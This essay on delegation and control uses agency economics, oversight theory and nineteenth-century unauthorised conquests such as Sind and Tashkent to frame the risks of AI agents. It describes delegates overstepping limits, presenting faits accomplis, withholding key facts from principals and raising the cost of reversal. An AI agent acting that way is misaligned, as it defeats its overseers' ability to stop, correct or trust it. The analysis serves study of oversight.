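# When Capable Delegates Outgrew Their Institutional Controls: Colonial Officials, Commanders, Intelligence Agencies and AI Agents

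## What delegation is and how to tell whether a delegate overstepped

Delegation means giving someone else a task and some power to decide how to carry it out. Large organisations depend on it. Imperial governments delegated to governors who lived months away by ship, armies delegate to officers who can see the ground, and cabinets delegate to intelligence agencies whose methods most ministers could not follow. People now also delegate to AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction. In all these arrangements, the delegate knows more about the work than those responsible for it, and can often finish before they reply. History can partly answer whether such delegates stay within their limits and what keeps them there.

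The principal is the person or body that hands over a task and answers for the result, and the delegate is the one who acts for the principal. Economists and lawyers usually call the delegate an "agent", which causes confusion now that the word also means a kind of software. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the standard American legal definition of agency, under which both sides consent that one will act on the other's behalf and subject to the other's control.

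A restaurant owner sends a buyer to the fish market with instructions to spend no more than £600, buy no shellfish and get enough for tonight. These instructions are the buyer's bounds, the limits that a principal (here, the owner) sets on what a delegate (the buyer) may do. Bounds can come from an order, a law, a contract or a stated purpose, so "enough for tonight" counts as one, though it is vaguer than the £600 limit. Overstepping means acting outside the bounds without asking first. A buyer who brings back cheap lobster without asking has overstepped, even if it sells out that evening and the owner is delighted.

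### Why principals lose control

A principal's control over a delegate weakens when the delegate both has different aims and knows things about the task that the principal does not (information asymmetry). Nicholas Anderson sets out these two conditions in *Inadvertent Expansion*, a book about conquests that governments had not ordered. The owner loses nothing by trusting a buyer who knows far more about fish but wants exactly what the owner wants. The owner can also step in when the buyer has other plans, as long as the owner can see every stall and every price.

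Delegates and their superiors can have different aims without greed or disloyalty. Anderson attributes the difference mainly to their positions. Ministers in the capital had to consider the whole empire, rival powers and politics at home, so trouble on a distant border seemed minor to them. The officer on that border saw one stretch of territory with an enemy close by. Both could want the best for the empire and still disagree about whether to march. Moral hazard made the problem worse, because people take bigger risks when somebody else answers for the outcome, and a frontier officer could reasonably expect a powerful state to rescue him.

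Skilled delegates may also tend to be opinionated. Magazinnik, in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, a course taught at MIT, presents a model by the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty in which civil servants are either "slackers", who are there for the salary, or "zealots", who care about policy. Mastering a policy field takes effort, and government pays less than business does. Discretion makes the effort worthwhile because it lets civil servants use their expertise to move policy in a direction they like, but only zealots value that. The principal must therefore choose between clerks who know little and leave soon, and experts with strong preferences of their own. The model gives a reason to expect expertise and bias to occur together, though with only two types of people it cannot prove that neutral experts do not exist.

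Principals have three standard remedies. They can select delegates whose aims resemble their own, use rewards and sanctions to align delegates' aims with theirs, or monitor the work to narrow the information gap. Anderson judges all three weak in nineteenth-century empires. Governments had so many remote, low-prestige posts to fill that they could not be selective. Sanctions were hard to use because the public at home often sided with officers who had disobeyed, and monitoring officials overseas cost too much. Kolt doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work on AI agents, which make decisions that people cannot easily interpret, at great speed and in great numbers.

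### Police patrols and fire alarms

Monitoring can take the principal a lot of effort or almost none, depending on who does the checking. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) named two forms of oversight, and political scientists still use the terms. In police-patrol oversight, the principal examines a sample of the delegate's work on its own initiative, to catch and discourage violations, as when the restaurant owner weighs the crates on random Tuesdays. In fire-alarm oversight, the principal sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups examine the delegate's decisions, complain about them and seek a remedy, and then waits for complaints. The restaurant owner uses this form when relying on the chef to complain about the smell.

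The *Congressional Oversight Manual* (Wilhelm, Garvey and Davis, 2021) gives the yearly budget hearings for US federal agencies as an example of patrol oversight. Its example of alarm oversight is the 2014 scandal over veterans who died while waiting for medical care. News organisations and the veterans department's own inspector general reported on the waiting lists, and Congress responded once it knew how bad the problem was.

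Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. As Magazinnik summarises the argument, other people monitor agencies at their own expense, while politicians can spend their time on problems that voters already care about and take credit for fixing them. McCubbins and Schwartz concluded that the American bureaucracy was far more accountable to Congress than the scarcity of patrols suggested. Lupia and McCubbins (1994), in *Learning from Oversight*, describe a field split between scholars who assume that expert officials will systematically mislead legislators, making delegation equivalent to abdication, and scholars who assume that oversight solves the problem. Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* examines the question using data on more than 14,000 agency "infractions" and finds that congressional oversight has a significant effect on what agencies do.

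An alarm works only if someone sees the act, dares to complain and reaches the principal while there is still time to act. Complainants have their own interests, so some alarms are false, and silence may mean that nobody objects or that nobody knows. When a delegate works in secret or far away, there are few witnesses whom the principal will hear.

### Formal and real authority

A principal can keep every legal power to decide and still decide very little. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. In their model, the delegate investigates possible projects and recommends one. The principal may investigate them too, which takes time. If the principal learns the facts, it picks the project that suits it best. Otherwise it approves whatever the delegate proposes, because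 overruling in ignorance could easily produce something worse.

A minister can keep formal authority over every decision while the department holds most of the real authority. Suppose, using invented figures, that the minister understands the matter in 20 percent of cases and the department understands it in 90 percent, independently of each other. The minister then makes the decision in 20 percent of cases. In another 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), the minister signs what the department proposes, and in the remaining 8 percent neither side knows enough to act.

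Aghion and Tirole show that closer checking weakens a delegate's incentive to investigate carefully. The delegate's reward for that work is the chance of getting its own proposal through, and that chance shrinks as the principal learns more. If a minister is informed in 60 percent of cases instead of 20 percent, the department's incentive to do its own research falls by half. Aghion and Tirole distinguish this from cases such as embezzlement or tax fraud, where both sides know beforehand what counts as wrong and closer checking improves behaviour. Principals should therefore enforce the limits of a delegation strictly and second-guess choices within those limits sparingly.

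Overload and urgency also give delegates more real authority. The less time there is before a decision loses its value, the sooner the principal in the model stops investigating and approves the proposal. A delegate with a proposal the principal would dislike might gain by submitting it late, though a suspicious principal could read the lateness as a warning.

Vague bounds have a similar effect. In an example Magazinnik takes from the political scientist Rachel Potter, many Americans credit President Obama's health care law with giving women contraception at no charge. The law's more than 2,400 pages did not settle the point, so the Department of Health and Human Services settled it by writing a rule. Congress could have overturned that rule, but the department had moved first. The department did not overstep, because the law had set no limit on what it could decide here.

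### When delegating is worth the loss

*Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek 2004) uses a simple model to weigh what the delegate knows against what the delegate wants. Let θ be the right decision from the principal's point of view and y the decision actually made. The principal's loss is the squared distance between them, (y − θ)². The delegate knows θ exactly but prefers a decision larger by a fixed amount b, the bias.

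A principal who knows only the average of θ does best by choosing that average. The expected loss is then the variance of θ, which is its average squared distance from the mean. A principal who delegates gets y = θ + b, so the loss is always b². Delegation therefore has the lower expected loss when b² is smaller than the variance.

In the fish market example, suppose the owner's best guess is ten crates, with a variance of 9, so the guess is typically wrong by about three. The buyer can see what is fresh and cheap, and knows the right number, but always buys two crates too many because he likes to impress the stallholders. If the loss is the square of the error, the owner loses 9 on average by fixing the order in advance and 4 by leaving it to the buyer. If a reliable price list the night before cuts the variance to 1, the average loss from deciding alone falls to 1 while the loss from delegating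 stays at 4, so the owner should take the decision back.

The owner could also ask for the buyer's advice and then decide. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found in 1982 that a biased adviser can credibly give only coarse information, because the listener discounts anything precise as exaggeration. Bengt Holmström began a different line of work in the 1970s, in which the principal sets bounds by committing to a range of permitted decisions and lets the delegate choose within it. Wouter Dessein found in 2002 that full delegation does better than asking for advice unless the conflict of aims is large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

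The table works these options through for the fish market, on the added assumption that every order in the possible range is equally likely.

| Arrangement | Expected loss, variance 9 | Expected loss, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Owner decides alone | 9 | 1 |
| Owner hears advice, then decides | 6.25 | 1 |
| Buyer decides freely | 4 | 4 |
| Buyer decides, up to the best cap | about 3 | 1 |

With a variance of 9, the right order lies between about 5 and 15 crates. The owner can believe advice only about whether it is above or below six. The best cap is about 13 crates. It curbs the buyer's excess on the busiest days and leaves other orders alone, so a bounded delegate serves the owner better than a free one. With a variance of 1, no advice is credible and the best cap is ten crates. The buyer would hit that cap every time, so the owner has in effect taken back the decision.

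The cap works only if the owner respects the buyer's choices below it. Decision rights inside a firm are "loaned, not owned", a phrase Alonso and Matouschek repeat from earlier economists. An owner who sees an order for ten crates can work out that eight would have been right, and will be tempted to cut the order. Once the buyer expects that, the owner can no longer infer the right amount from the orders. In their model, the principal holds back only because it wants honest proposals from delegates in future dealings.

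If the work becomes harder for the principal to understand and the variance rises from 9 to 25, the case for delegating gets much stronger, even though the delegate is no more trustworthy than before. A principal who follows the model gives more power to more capable delegates simply because deciding without them has become worse.

The model also treats the bias as known and constant, though a real principal may discover it only after years. It ignores the delegate's influence over what the principal learns, although Aghion and Tirole show that a subordinate with sufficiently different aims will withhold information from a superior who can overrule the subordinate. Most importantly, it leaves out irreversible decisions. A buyer who takes two crates too many today can repeat the mistake tomorrow for the same small loss, but a war or a leaked secret can do permanent damage. Suppose one delegated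 decision in a hundred does such damage, which the principal scores at 1,000 and would have avoided. That adds 10 to the expected loss from delegating, raising it from 4 to 14, well above the 9 from deciding in ignorance. At one in two hundred the two options tie, so the choice can depend on a probability that very few principals know to within a factor of two.

### Loop time

Whether a principal can stop an act depends on timing. Loop time is the time for news to reach the principal, for the principal to make a decision, and for the order to return:

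loop time = travel time of the news + time to decide + travel time of the order

When the Russian explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur basin on his own initiative in 1850, a message from Saint Petersburg took at least five months to get a reply. Two years later, when a British commodore set off a war in Burma, a message from London took about four. Both figures come from Anderson. A report from the frontier needed the same two journeys to get an answer, plus the time ministers spent arguing. Faster messages shorten only the travel, so a cabinet that takes three weeks to agree still has a loop time of at least three weeks.

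A principal can halt an act partway only if the act takes longer than the loop, the time needed for a report to reach the principal and an order to return. A shorter act is over before the order to stop arrives. The principal then faces a fait accompli, an act completed before anyone could forbid it, and can either ratify it, which means approving afterwards what it had not authorised, or reverse it, where that is possible. Making the delegate ask before starting prevents this, but it delays every request by a full loop, including the urgent ones and the many that the principal would have approved.

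Reversing a delegate's work also causes the principal a loss. Aghion and Tirole consider an arrangement in which the delegate may begin without approval and the principal may stop the work later. If stopping it causes the principal a loss of 5, the principal will tolerate work that would cause a loss of 2 but stop work that would cause a loss of 10. A delegate who can estimate the principal's loss from stopping the work knows roughly how far it can go without being stopped. The right to reverse does not protect the principal when an act cannot be undone.

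How soon a principal learns what a delegate has done also depends on the review cycle, the interval at which the principal examines the delegate's actions. If nothing alerts the principal sooner, the wait for the next review adds to the delay. An owner who can phone the buyer in seconds but checks the accounts once a month will learn about most purchases weeks late.

### Five questions for judging a case

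People use "rogue" for officials who broke explicit orders and also for officials who did what their superiors privately hoped. Five questions separate these cases:

1. Was there a clear limit?
2. Did the delegate know about it?
3. Did the delegate cross it?
4. Did the principal secretly want the delegate to cross it?
5. What followed?

The lobster purchase is an easy case. The owner ruled out shellfish, and nobody hinted that the buyer could ignore the rule. The buyer heard it and bought lobster anyway, which was overstepping. The owner was pleased and so ratified the purchase afterward, which taught the buyer that the rule is negotiable.

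One particular question usually makes a real case difficult, and with AI agents it may be the first. Kolt discusses a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The instruction sets a goal but almost no limits, so anyone who later claims the agent overstepped has to rely on limits the user never stated.

It can be unclear whether a delegate knew the limit, because some delegates prefer not to know. Thomas Robert Bugeaud, who commanded French forces in Algeria, advised officers facing the enemy to ignore precise orders from above. Anderson quotes him as saying, "One should burn instructions so as to avoid the temptation of reading them." A delegate who deliberately avoids learning the limit should be treated as having known it.

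The hardest question to answer is whether leaders secretly wanted the act. Leaders who want something done without taking the blame can give orders in a way that lets them later deny having given them, a practice called plausible deniability. Ratifying the act afterwards is poor evidence that they wanted it beforehand, because the act changed their situation. Anderson finds leaders reluctantly assembling arguments for keeping territory that they would hardly have made for seizing it. Better evidence comes from before the act: private letters, whether leaders repeated or dropped their warnings, and whether they sent or withheld troops and money.

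How a delegate was treated afterward matters mostly for its effect on the next delegate. The same act can lead to a reprimand or a promotion, and other officials will notice which.

### The selection problem

Any collection of such cases will make delegates look worse than they were, because a governor who started a war prompted inquiries, parliamentary debates and eventually biographies, while one who obeyed an inconvenient order left a line in a letter book.

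Histories can make overstepping look far more common than it was. Suppose distant officials made 10,000 decisions and overstepped in 50 of them. If historians wrote up 40 of those 50 and 160 of the other 9,950, overstepping would appear in 20 percent of the recorded cases, though the true rate was 0.5 percent.

Some oversteps also get left out of histories. Anderson observes that when a government refused territory its officers had seized, most historians treated it as a non-event and few wrote about it. Counting how often a principal overrules its delegates can also mislead because, as Aghion and Tirole point out, subordinates who expect a refusal do not make the proposal. A year without a veto may mean that the delegate is obedient, that the principal has stopped checking, or that the threat of a veto deters delegates from proposing what the principal would refuse.

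Anderson deals with part of the problem by listing every territorial expansion by a great power between 1816 and 2014 and sorting the cases by whether the government at home had authorised them. He then pairs conquests that governments accepted with others that they refused. The list gives the share of expansions that began without permission, but not the share of officials who overstepped, because it leaves out officials who could have seized territory and didn't. To estimate that second share, a historian would need to follow a full set of delegates who had the means, a motive and a known limit, including those to whom nothing much happened.

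## How slow communication loosened control over empires

A government that waited months for a reply, as Russia's did from the Amur and Britain's from Burma, could tell an officer what it wanted but could rarely stop him once he had begun. Messages could be too slow even when a government could reach its officers overland. On 6 April 1818 the American general Andrew Jackson attacked a Spanish fort at St Marks in Florida. Documents cited in Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* show that the news reached Washington on 4 May, 28 days later. An order to stop, written that same day and carried at the same speed, would have reached Jackson on about 1 June. By 29 May, about three days earlier, he had already taken Pensacola and issued a proclamation saying so.

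Between Britain and India, the loop shrank from a year or more to about half a day in roughly forty years. Headrick (2010), in *A Double-Edged Sword*, gives these times for a message travelling one way:

| Date | Route | Time one way |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 1830s | Sailing ship around Africa | 4 to 6 months |
| 1830 | First steamer from Bombay to Suez, then on to London | 59 days |
| By 1858 | Regular steamers, with a land crossing of Egypt | 4 to 6 weeks |
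| 1865 | Telegraph line through the Ottoman Empire | about 6 days 9 hours |
| 1870 | Submarine cable | 6 hours |
| By 1900 | Submarine cable | 1 to 2 hours for most messages |

Transport caused only part of the delay. In 1852 Lord Dalhousie, the governor-general who introduced the telegraph to India, complained that Indian business moved slowly because so many boards and officials in Britain and India wrote to each other for more information.

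Ministers still expected the telegraph to help them control officials abroad. In November 1878 Michael Hicks Beach, the British colonial secretary, wrote of his representative in southern Africa, "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." The next year the representative conquered the Zulu kingdom without London's permission, as Anderson recounts in *Inadvertent Expansion*.

### Counting conquests that the capital had not ordered

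Anderson tested the idea behind Hicks Beach's complaint on a larger scale. The dataset in *Inadvertent Expansion* lists 258 territorial expansions by nine great powers between 1816 and 2014. An expansion counts if the power used force or pressure to take foreign land that someone else inhabited or claimed, intended to keep it, and succeeded. These rules exclude the American purchase of Alaska, temporary occupations, and failed invasions such as Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941.

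Anderson looked for the person who had ordered each expansion. He coded a case as "intentional" if he found evidence that the head of government or a senior minister, such as the foreign, defence or colonial minister, had ordered or approved it in advance. In wartime, approval from the military high command also counted. Approval from a governor or local commander did not count. To code a case as "inadvertent", he looked for a primary source or at least two secondary sources showing that nobody in the capital had approved it beforehand. All but three of these cases met that standard.

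Anderson's work was slow because historians tend to explain why an empire wanted a place but leave out who gave the order, as in a sentence such as "Russia took the Amur." He coded 251 of the 258 cases and found that 55 of them, or 22 percent, had begun without authority from the capital. The share would be 24 percent if all seven uncoded cases were unauthorised and 21 percent if none were.

Britain accounts for 20 of the 55 cases and France for 19. Russia has seven, Germany and Japan four each, and the United States one, Jackson's Florida. The 55 cases date from 1818 to 1932 and range in size from Pacific islands to Manchuria, which had tens of millions of people.

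These 55 cases include more than oversteps. Some officers defied direct orders, while others acted where the capital had said nothing and so crossed, at most, an implied limit. A few of the people involved were not delegates. Carl Peters, for example, had no government task to exceed when his private colonial organisation annexed land in East Africa in the 1880s. Anderson describes such cases as private citizens usurping the state's authority.

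### The telegraph result

If slow messages weakened control, unauthorised conquests should be rarer where the capital could send messages quickly. Anderson recorded whether each territory had a station on the global telegraph network when the great power took it. He also recorded whether the conquest posed a geopolitical risk, meaning that it involved another great power's land, borders, allies or agreements, or the land of a strong regional state such as the Ottoman Empire.

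| Condition | Unauthorised share when present | Unauthorised share when absent | Gap | Gap with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph station in the territory | 8% | 38% | 30 points | 23 points |
| Geopolitical risk | 9% | 32% | 23 points | 14 points |

The last column comes from a regression, which estimates how much each factor shifts the chance that a conquest was unauthorised while holding the other factors fixed. The control variables are the year, the distance from the capital, whether a wider war was going on, whether the power took the land by diplomacy or force, the state's ability to gather information, whether it was a democracy, and its relative strength. Anderson's standard errors imply a plausible range of about 9 to 38 points for the telegraph and 3 to 25 for risk, so the direction of both effects is fairly secure but their size is uncertain.

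Unauthorised conquests were on average about 1,500 kilometres further from the capital than others, but distance had no measurable effect after controlling for the telegraph. There was also no measurable difference between democracies and autocracies, or between governments that were good at collecting information and those that were bad at it.

Anderson reran the analysis with a different statistical model, other measures of distance and political system, and controls for each power and each region, added one at a time. The telegraph result held in every test. The risk result lost statistical significance when he controlled for sub-Saharan Africa, which accounted for 24 of the 55 unauthorised cases, so it may depend heavily on how European powers divided that region.

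Even in territory without a telegraph station, capitals had approved most conquests (75 of 120). Despite slow communication, a government could decide on a war in advance, write the orders, and wait months to learn how it had gone.

### Doubts about the inference

The 22 percent figure covers only seizures that the capital kept, and it does not measure how often delegates disobeyed. Anderson suspects that unauthorised ventures failed or were refused more often than planned ones because they were less prepared, and that embarrassed governments hid some of the rest. If he is right, unauthorised ventures made up more than 22 percent of all attempts.

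Comparing shares also makes the telegraph result harder to interpret. In connected territory, delegates began 10 conquests without authorisation and capitals approved 121. In unconnected territory, delegates began 45 and capitals approved 75. The unauthorised share was therefore lower in connected territory partly because capitals approved more conquests there, especially during the late nineteenth-century scramble for colonies and the two world wars, when the network already covered much of the world. If capitals had approved only 75 there too, the unauthorised share would have been 12 percent instead of 8, still far below the 38 percent in unconnected territory. But this comparison doesn't account for how many officers near each kind of territory had the chance to seize it.

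The telegraph could also change how a conquest is classified without changing who wanted it. An officer in 1840 might seize a neighbouring harbour and then write home about it. His successor in 1890 might telegraph for permission, describing the danger in his own words, and receive it the same day. Under Anderson's rule, the 1840 seizure is unauthorised and the 1890 one is intentional, although the idea came from the officer both times. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the capital has regained formal authority, but the officer may have kept much of the real authority.

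The figures for risk have a related weakness. In Anderson's theory, risk matters mainly after an officer has taken land, when ministers decide whether to keep it. The dataset omits land that ministers gave back, so it cannot show whether officers avoided risky targets or took them and then had to return them.

Anderson names ten unauthorised conquests in territory that had a telegraph station. Six of them are doubtful evidence against the telegraph's importance, because they were seizures of German colonies during the First World War. The stations there began the war in enemy hands, so the British, French and Japanese governments may not have been able to use them to reach their own invading forces. Japan took three of the six, all island groups, in the same month, and these could reasonably count as a single event. The other four conquests were western Malaya in 1874, North Borneo in 1888,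 eastern Morocco in 1904, and Manchuria, where the problem was an army that its government could not discipline.

A more serious problem is that the telegraph arrived along with other changes. Controlling for the year removes a steady trend, but not sudden changes or differences between places. Headrick notes that cable companies depended on shipping firms, traders and news agencies for business. That gave the companies a reason to connect busy ports first. Even without the cable, a capital would have had more merchants and newspapers to keep it informed about such a port. The regression therefore cannot fully separate the effect of the telegraph from the effects of other things that made a place easier to monitor.

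Historians also dispute some of the individual cases. Anderson codes the Russian captures of Chimkent in 1864 and Tashkent in 1865 as unauthorised, following a long tradition that General Chernyaev took Tashkent against orders. Morrison (2020), in *The Search for a 'Natural' Frontier and the Fall of Tashkent, 1863–5*, argues that ambiguity lay behind Chernyaev's apparent disobedience. Steppe expeditions needed thousands of camels and tonnes of supplies, so they were hard to mount without help from St Petersburg. Counting both captures as authorised would lower the unauthorised share in territory without a telegraph only from 38 to 36 percent. But Tashkent is unusually well studied. Two secondary sources on a more obscure case may agree only because one copied the other, and nobody knows how many of those cases would survive the same scrutiny.

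The great powers have expanded only four times since 1945, and never without authorisation. But in *Inadvertent Expansion* Anderson also cites data by Dan Altman and Melissa Lee on attempted conquests by states of all sizes since 1950. In about one in five of these attempts, the military may have acted without orders from its civilian superiors. In 1983, for instance, Nigerian troops under General Muhammadu Buhari seized islands in Lake Chad against the president's orders. That share is close to the 22 percent for the great powers, though it includes failed attempts and rests on weaker evidence about orders. It suggests that fast communication does little to help a government control soldiers who do not fear it.

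### Why the cable left delegates in charge of the facts

Faster communication lets a government question its delegate sooner, but the government still has to rely on the delegate's answer. Anderson quotes a historian of Russian Central Asia who said the real power of local officers lay in "their monopoly of information". Ministers could hardly resist an officer's case for marching when everything they knew about the danger came from him.

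The telegraph network also had gaps because cables reached coasts well before the interior. A minister might get a message to a port quickly, but it would then travel slowly to the troops on the move. Even when an order arrived in time, an officer with nobody from the capital beside him could pretend not to have understood it.

He had a decent excuse in the early years of the telegraph. On the overland lines of the 1860s, sending twenty words to India cost two pounds seventeen shillings, and many of the operators who relayed messages knew no English and garbled the text. Twenty words were enough to forbid an attack but too few to explain the state of a frontier well enough for a minister in London to judge whether attacking was wise.

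### What the telegraph did in Ceylon

Many historians assumed that the telegraph's speed must have moved power from governors to ministers. Fletcher (2012), in *Communicating Empire*, tested this for Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, by reading the colonial government's telegrams alongside its letters. A letter to London took about a month and a telegram about four hours. Before the cable, the governor usually acted first and the secretary of state approved or objected afterwards. With the cable, the secretary of state could in principle answer before the governor acted.

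The telegraph sometimes gave London a chance to object before a colony acted. In May 1873 the governor telegraphed a proposal to pay gratuities to disbanded riflemen a week before the relevant bill passed. Yet telegrams made up less than an eighth of official correspondence. Letters carried the analysis, and Colonial Office officials wrote comments in the wide margins of paper files as they moved up the hierarchy. Telegrams often just supported the post. One from 1876 reads, "Please do not appoint auditor till you can hear by mail." The governor's formal powers did not shrink either. The Colonial Office's published rules of 1867 and 1878 both allowed him to act on his own and report later.

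A banking crisis in Ceylon in 1884 showed how a governor might act when he had a working cable. The Oriental Bank Corporation, whose notes circulated throughout the colony, suspended payments on 3 May. The governor reached Colombo early on Monday 5 May, and the managers of two other banks wanted the government to guarantee the failed bank's notes, worth 3.2 million rupees. He agreed, and within five days trade was almost back to normal.

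That same Monday he telegraphed London about the bank's failure and the government's lost balances, but did not mention the notes. London learned of that decision only from his report of 10 May. The telegraph lines were open, and between 3 and 16 May the British Treasury and the governors of Ceylon, Hong Kong and the Straits Settlements exchanged thirty telegrams about the collapse.

The governor explained that a delay of even a few hours would have been disastrous, and that a telegram could not give a full or fair idea of the danger. The first point has some merit. He expected panic by Tuesday morning, and a question and answer at four hours each would have taken eight hours, not counting the time London needed to decide. But the need for speed does not explain why he left a decision he had already made out of his telegrams for days. A Colonial Office official asked in the margin of the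 report why he had concealed it. Fletcher suspects that he wanted to protect his independence, but concedes that nobody can be sure.

He probably did not exceed his authority, since the colonial rules let governors act alone in an emergency, subject to later approval. But fast communication helps the principal only when the delegate reports what matters, and here the delegate chose what to report.

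Fletcher concludes that the telegraph supplemented the old system without transforming it, which can be reconciled with Anderson's result. Fletcher's one-eighth figure counts messages, and a government may need only one telegram to forbid a war. A governor who knows that London can reach him by the afternoon may also drop a risky plan without being told to, which would leave no record in the archive. Fletcher's three crises were a cholera outbreak, a riot and the bank failure, none of which gave the governor a chance to seize territory. The Ceylon evidence weighs most heavily against the broader claim that the telegraph reduced governors to carrying out London's orders.

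The telegraph did more to weaken a delegate's control over information when other people could use it too. In March 1886 two traders in Trincomalee, about 250 kilometres from the governor's residence in the hills, telegraphed him to complain about the local British official. They reported that he was enforcing a ban on shop awnings by throwing goods into the street and horsewhipping people, and that shopkeepers had closed their shops until the governor acted. A letter could have taken a week, and etiquette would have sent it to the governor's secretary first. The telegram was what McCubbins and Schwartz call a fire alarm, and it reached the governor without passing through the accused official. The governor told his secretary to wire the official for the facts and to warn him against using force unless it was absolutely necessary. By the following January the official held a post on the south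 coast, though Fletcher could not establish whether the telegrams contributed to the move.

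## Why governments accepted conquests they had not ordered

When news of an unauthorised conquest reached the capital, it was too late for ministers to forbid it, but they could still give the territory back. *Inadvertent Expansion* therefore divides these episodes into two steps. First, a delegate takes territory without permission, which is easier where messages travel slowly. Then the government ratifies or reverses the conquest. The 55 unauthorised conquests in Anderson's dataset are those that governments ratified, often while complaining about the officer responsible.

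Anderson names three pressures to accept. The first is that the delegate has already lost soldiers and spent money on the conquest, and withdrawal recovers neither. The second is domestic politics. The public and other officials tend to side with their countrymen on the frontier no matter who started the fight, and ministers who object risk looking unpatriotic. The third is national honour. A government that had never wanted a place might still fear that leaving it would look weak, especially to the people it ruled next door. After the unauthorised annexation of the Amur basin, Tsar Nicholas I said, "Where once the Russian flag has been raised, never shall it be lowered."

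A government could sensibly reject a conquest in advance and keep it afterwards. To see why, let V be the value of the territory, A the cost of taking it, G the cost of governing it, and W the lost prestige and anger at home that withdrawing would cause.

Before the conquest: take the territory if V > A + G

After the conquest: keep the territory if V > G − W

Suppose, with invented figures, that A is 8, G is 5 and W is 3. Ministers would order the conquest only if the territory were worth more than 13, but once an officer has taken it, they will keep it if it is worth more than 2. They would therefore keep a territory worth 4, because keeping it loses 1 and withdrawing loses 3. This choice doesn't depend on the sunk-cost fallacy, since A no longer affects it. If ministers also feel that withdrawal would waste the lives already lost, W rises and they will keep territory worth even less.

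An ambitious delegate could raise W on purpose. When the mining magnate Cecil Rhodes set out in 1890 to take what became Rhodesia, he recruited young men from influential families so that London would feel more pressure to rescue the expedition if it got into trouble. Other delegates ran press campaigns, sent allies on speaking tours or lobbied members of the government. They warned in their dispatches that the locals respected only force, or that rival powers were watching.

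### Sind, 1843

In 1842 Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general of India, sent Major General Sir Charles Napier to Sind, now a province of Pakistan, to impose a harsher treaty on its rulers. Napier wanted more than a treaty, and wrote in his journal that year, "We have no right to seize Scinde; yet we shall do so" (quoted in *Inadvertent Expansion*). In late January 1843 he marched on Hyderabad with about 3,000 men, and in mid-February he beat an army nearly four times as large at Miani. His force had 63 dead and 193 wounded, and enemy losses may have reached 6,000. He then exiled the rulers and declared Sind British.

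Nobody in London had approved Napier's conquest of Sind. The directors of the East India Company, which governed British India, passed a resolution condemning his actions and calling for the territory's return. Prime Minister Robert Peel privately called the conquest "unconscionable folly". The cabinet was far more guarded in public, and it kept Sind, which was the size of New York State and had nearly two million people. William Gladstone, a cabinet member, later explained that "the mischief of retaining it was less than the mischief of abandoning it", which is the second inequality in words. Keeping Sind also looked safe, since Napier had crushed the local rulers and no other strong state had major interests there.

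Ellenborough defended the conquest in a letter to Queen Victoria. He argued that a balance among several states kept the peace in Europe, but that the British had to remain supreme in India, where "the least appearance of weakness" would unite everyone against them. Napier had the support of his immediate superior, but both men had gone further than London had ordered. Napier stayed on as governor of Sind until 1847. The Company's directors recalled Ellenborough in 1844, and Peel's government made him an earl that same year.

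### Tashkent, 1865

By the early 1860s Russia had two lines of forts running into the Central Asian steppe, with a gap of more than 1,000 kilometres between them, and ministers wanted to join them. In the spring of 1863 Lieutenant Colonel Mikhail Chernyaev went to survey the gap, with instructions from the governor-general at Orenburg to be peaceable and use arms only in extreme necessity. *Inadvertent Expansion* recounts that the defenders of the town of Suzaq fired on him, and he bombarded the town until it surrendered. This shocked the governor-general. But Alexander Gorchakov, the usually cautious foreign minister, was pleased that Chernyaev had brought the government closer to its goal at so little expense.

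In February 1864 Chernyaev received orders to occupy and fortify Aulie-Ata, further east. He took it by early June, wrote to his parents that this was the final goal of the year's campaign, and became a major general. In July he marched on Chimkent, a city about 160 kilometres away in the khanate of Kokand, but failed to take it. Dmitry Miliutin, the war minister, intended to move the frontier there, but only later. In August Chernyaev wrote to the general staff, "I have decided to conquer Chimkent on my own responsibility," and in September he stormed it, reportedly leading his men through a water pipe in the city wall.

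Miliutin had sent a telegram ordering Chernyaev "in no case" to go further than planned, and grumbled that instructions always arrived too late. When he heard that Chimkent had fallen, he asked who could guarantee that Chernyaev wouldn't take Tashkent next. Tsar Alexander II called the conquest "a glorious affair" and gave Chernyaev the St George's Cross, Third Class.

Within days of taking Chimkent, Chernyaev set out for Tashkent, the largest city in Central Asia. He lost 16 dead and 62 wounded and had to retreat, and the tsar regretted a "useless assault". *‘Nechto Eroticheskoe’, 'Courir après l'ombre'?* (Morrison, 2014) quotes a rebuke from the governor of Western Siberia. The governor had learned of the attack from private letters because three of Chernyaev's reports had left it out.

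Ministers now stated the limit plainly. In November 1864 Gorchakov assured the European powers that the Russian advance would end at Chimkent. On 2 February 1865 Miliutin wrote that Chernyaev should "undertake nothing" without specific orders and reinforcements. Three weeks later Gorchakov wrote that the government had decided not to bring Tashkent into the empire. Chernyaev knew he was under restraint. In January he had complained to a friend that he would already have driven the Kokandis out of the city if his instructions had not stopped him.

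In late April he set out again with 1,300 men and twelve guns. On 2 May he informed Orenburg that the schemes of the emir of Bukhara, a neighbouring ruler, had forced him to advance without waiting for reinforcements. He cut off Tashkent's water and beat a Kokandi force of 6,000 that attacked his siege lines. On 11 June, four days before he assaulted the city with 1,950 men, he was already making the argument from honour, writing that withdrawing would give the emir "vast prestige" in Central Asia. The city surrendered on 17 June, after 28 Russians had been killed and 88 wounded.

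The tsar again used the word "glorious" and ordered rewards. Gorchakov and Miliutin agreed that Chernyaev should eventually withdraw and leave Tashkent independent, but the emir was demanding that the Russians go. "We cannot retreat now," Gorchakov wrote on 23 July, while complaining about the insubordination. Britain, the rival that worried him most, accepted Russian assurances. The governor-general of Orenburg annexed Tashkent in August 1866.

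By then Tsar Alexander had recalled Chernyaev, who had kept defying orders after the conquest and mismanaged the money for the occupation. Alexander still received him with an embrace at the Winter Palace, and the War Ministry soon put all the blame on Bukhara in its accounts of the affair. In 1882 Chernyaev returned to Tashkent as governor-general.

### When governments refused

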